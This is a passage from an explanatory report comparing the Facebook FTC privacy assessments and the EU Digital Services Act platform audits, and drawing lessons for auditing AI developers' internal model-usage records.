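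According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018), it isn't clear whether Facebook told PwC about the problem. If it didn't, PwC was depending on the company to disclose its own failures. If it did, PwC apparently decided that the problem didn't affect its conclusion. Readers couldn't tell which, because more than half of the 54-page report was completely redacted.

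The criteria were also weak. In the passage Engadget quotes, Facebook identifies the material risks and assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient, and PwC then tests the controls. PwC might never test for a risk that Facebook left out. The phrase "sufficient effectiveness" came from the FTC's order, so having a regulator write the criteria didn't make them measurable.

The Daily Herald reported that companies under FTC privacy orders hire their own reviewers and in some cases set the review criteria. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, said the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap". Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied these assessments, criticized them in 2018 for letting reviewers rely on management's assertions where the public would expect an audit.

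In July 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, partly by taking inadequate steps against apps that it knew were breaking its rules. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which a court approved in 2020. The new order changed the assessments in several ways:

- The assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and identify the evidence for its conclusions. It may not rely primarily on assertions by management.
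- Facebook may not mislead the assessor. When an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, the company must report it to the assessor and the FTC, normally within 30 days.
- The assessor reports to a board committee of independent directors.
- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance, and a false certification can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

These changes seem to have helped. In May 2023, the FTC announced that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program that posed substantial risks to the public. Such a review is more useful than one that overlooks a scandal, though the FTC had a reason to stress the bad news because it was seeking tougher restrictions on the company at the time.

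The criticism of management's assertions doesn't rule out an examination under AT-C 205, because there the assertion is only the claim the auditor tests. The criticism applies when the auditor accepts management's word as evidence for that claim, for example by asking the head of research whether all the clusters are logged and writing down the answer.

The incident rule is the part most worth copying. Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, could promise to tell its auditor within 30 days about any suspected misuse of a model by staff or executives. The auditor would then check those reports against security tickets, disciplinary cases and whistleblower complaints, because management is most likely to leave out the incidents that reflect worst on it.

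### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online services, with extra duties for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each such platform or search engine must pay for an independent audit every year. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

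| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Platforms and search engines in the comparison** | 19 | 23 |
| **Overall opinion negative** | 84% | 83% |
| **Individual duties: positive** | 72% | 79% |
| **Individual duties: positive with comments** | 17% | 15% |
| **Individual duties: negative** | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look bad because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as a platform that fails 20. This rule prevents a company from hiding a failure among dozens of successes, but it makes the overall opinion nearly useless for comparing companies. Readers of a report on usage records would similarly need the result for each criterion.

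The percentages for individual duties appear to exclude those on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so they may make the platforms look more compliant than they are. KPMG also does some of these audits itself. Even so, some areas improved greatly. Negative conclusions on advertising archives, which let the public search a platform's ads, fell from roughly 63% to 19%, and those on systems that recommend content fell to zero. More lenient auditing may explain some of the improvement, but platforms also had a list of specific faults and a year to fix them.

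The published reports are much more informative than a certificate. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) sets out the criterion, the materiality threshold and the auditor's procedures duty by duty. That makes it possible to see how much BDO, the accounting firm that audited X in the second round, actually tested:

| What BDO did | Number of duties |
|---|---|
| Reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments | 51 |
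| Checked only the design of the controls, because no relevant events had been reported | 14 |
| Reached no conclusion, because the European Commission was investigating X | 10 |
| **Total** | **75** |

The 14 duties with no reported events deserve more attention than they might get. They include the duty to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. Perhaps no case arose, but a company could also report none because it hadn't looked. If Larkfield said that no executive had used a model without safeguards all year, its auditor should check the weight-loading records before accepting that there was nothing to test.

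BDO gave a negative overall opinion even though it reached no negative conclusion on any duty. Facebook and Instagram's auditor had a similar gap in its evidence but gave no overall opinion. This difference is a good reason to agree on the forms of opinion before the work begins.

Auditors also often found platforms' controls too immature to rely on. At Zalando, a clothing retailer, the auditor never considered the controls sufficient to support a conclusion and had to test the underlying activity as well. The same could easily happen in the first year of an engagement with an AI developer, so the auditor should budget for testing far more individual records than the plan requires.

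### Disputes over what the law requires

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights and public health. The law sets no standard for how thorough an assessment must be or how much risk may remain. In its report, BDO makes X responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks, as needed", and acknowledges that different acceptable benchmarks could produce materially different results.

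Most auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a safeguard, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Platforms must also do an extra assessment before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do one. They didn't say whether any particular launch should have triggered one, because they would have had to decide what "critical" meant.

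KPMG's figures for 2025 show how much the wording of a duty can matter:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the documents behind the assessment (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Notify people promptly of decisions on content they reported, and of how to appeal (16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

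Auditors rarely failed platforms on the vague duty to assess risks, but they failed 43% of them on the much more specific duty to send notices. An auditor can prove that a notice was late, but a platform can always argue that its risk assessment was good enough. That may explain the difference, though platforms may also be worse at sending notices.

This is encouraging for usage records, which resemble the second and third duties more than the first. An auditor can determine whether a company kept a record for two years. But if a criterion required Larkfield to "assess the risk of insider misuse", the auditor would probably treat it like Article 34 and suggest making Larkfield's written assessment clearer.

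Publishing the benchmarks helps even when the company chooses them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts platforms' own benchmarks among the reports' few useful disclosures. A regulator can also supply the missing detail later, as the European Commission did in July 2025 with guidelines on protecting children. Most companies measure themselves against those guidelines in this year's reports, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

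Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. This shows that an auditor can find against a paying client, but also that the finding doesn't necessarily change what the client does.

There is no reliable count of this year's opinions yet, because Scott and Jahangir wrote on December 1, when some of the 2026 reports were still missing.

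### How X replaced a critical auditor

FTI Consulting had also audited X in the first round, and its *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) was the only one of the 19 reports with negative conclusions on systemic risk, according to Albert. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but failed to produce it. FTI also reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the necessary documents, because it couldn't verify that they existed.

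X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law meant. It then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold many conclusions on matters under investigation. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

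An audit can therefore end without a conclusion where there is most reason for suspicion. In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on Facebook's and Instagram's handling of systemic risk because of investigations. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta, which owns both platforms, hadn't adequately assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

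The DSA can force a company to hire an auditor and publish the report, but the company can reject the auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons, and can hire a different auditor the next year. If the attorney general is investigating an Illinois developer, its auditor might be reluctant to comment on its logs. The contract should therefore require the auditor to keep testing and to publish the exceptions it finds, even if it withholds an opinion. The number of cluster jobs with no matching record, for example, doesn't depend on what a court later decides about the law.

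OpenAI will soon face these audits itself. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The audits will cover a service that OpenAI offers to the public, so they probably won't reveal what its staff do with unreleased models.

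### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

A VPN provider can put the same configuration on every server and leave it unchanged, so Deloitte could learn a lot about NordVPN by examining one well-run setup process. An auditor would learn much less by examining the setup process for a research cluster, because staff keep building new access paths.

The people under scrutiny are different too. Facebook's assessor mostly checked whether the company protected users' data from outsiders such as app developers, and DSA auditors examine how a company treats its users. An auditor of usage records would also check the conduct of the executives who run the company. The 2019 Facebook order comes closest to this because it makes the chief executive personally responsible for a certification, but the order covers users' data, not the chief executive's own use of the company's systems.

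There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than large platforms. With 23 sets of results, KPMG could show that almost all platforms have trouble with certain duties. If only two or three developers published reports on their usage records, readers couldn't tell whether 15 unexplained loads of model weights in a quarter was a good or bad result.

The most worrying difference is that outsiders can sometimes catch the other companies' failures without an auditor's help. Police can seize a VPN server, journalists exposed Cambridge Analytica, and anyone who reports an illegal post knows whether the platform replied. But if an executive at an AI developer used an unlogged model to plan a campaign against a legislator, the legislator would have no way to know a model was involved. An auditor's mistaken opinion that the log was complete could then stand for years.
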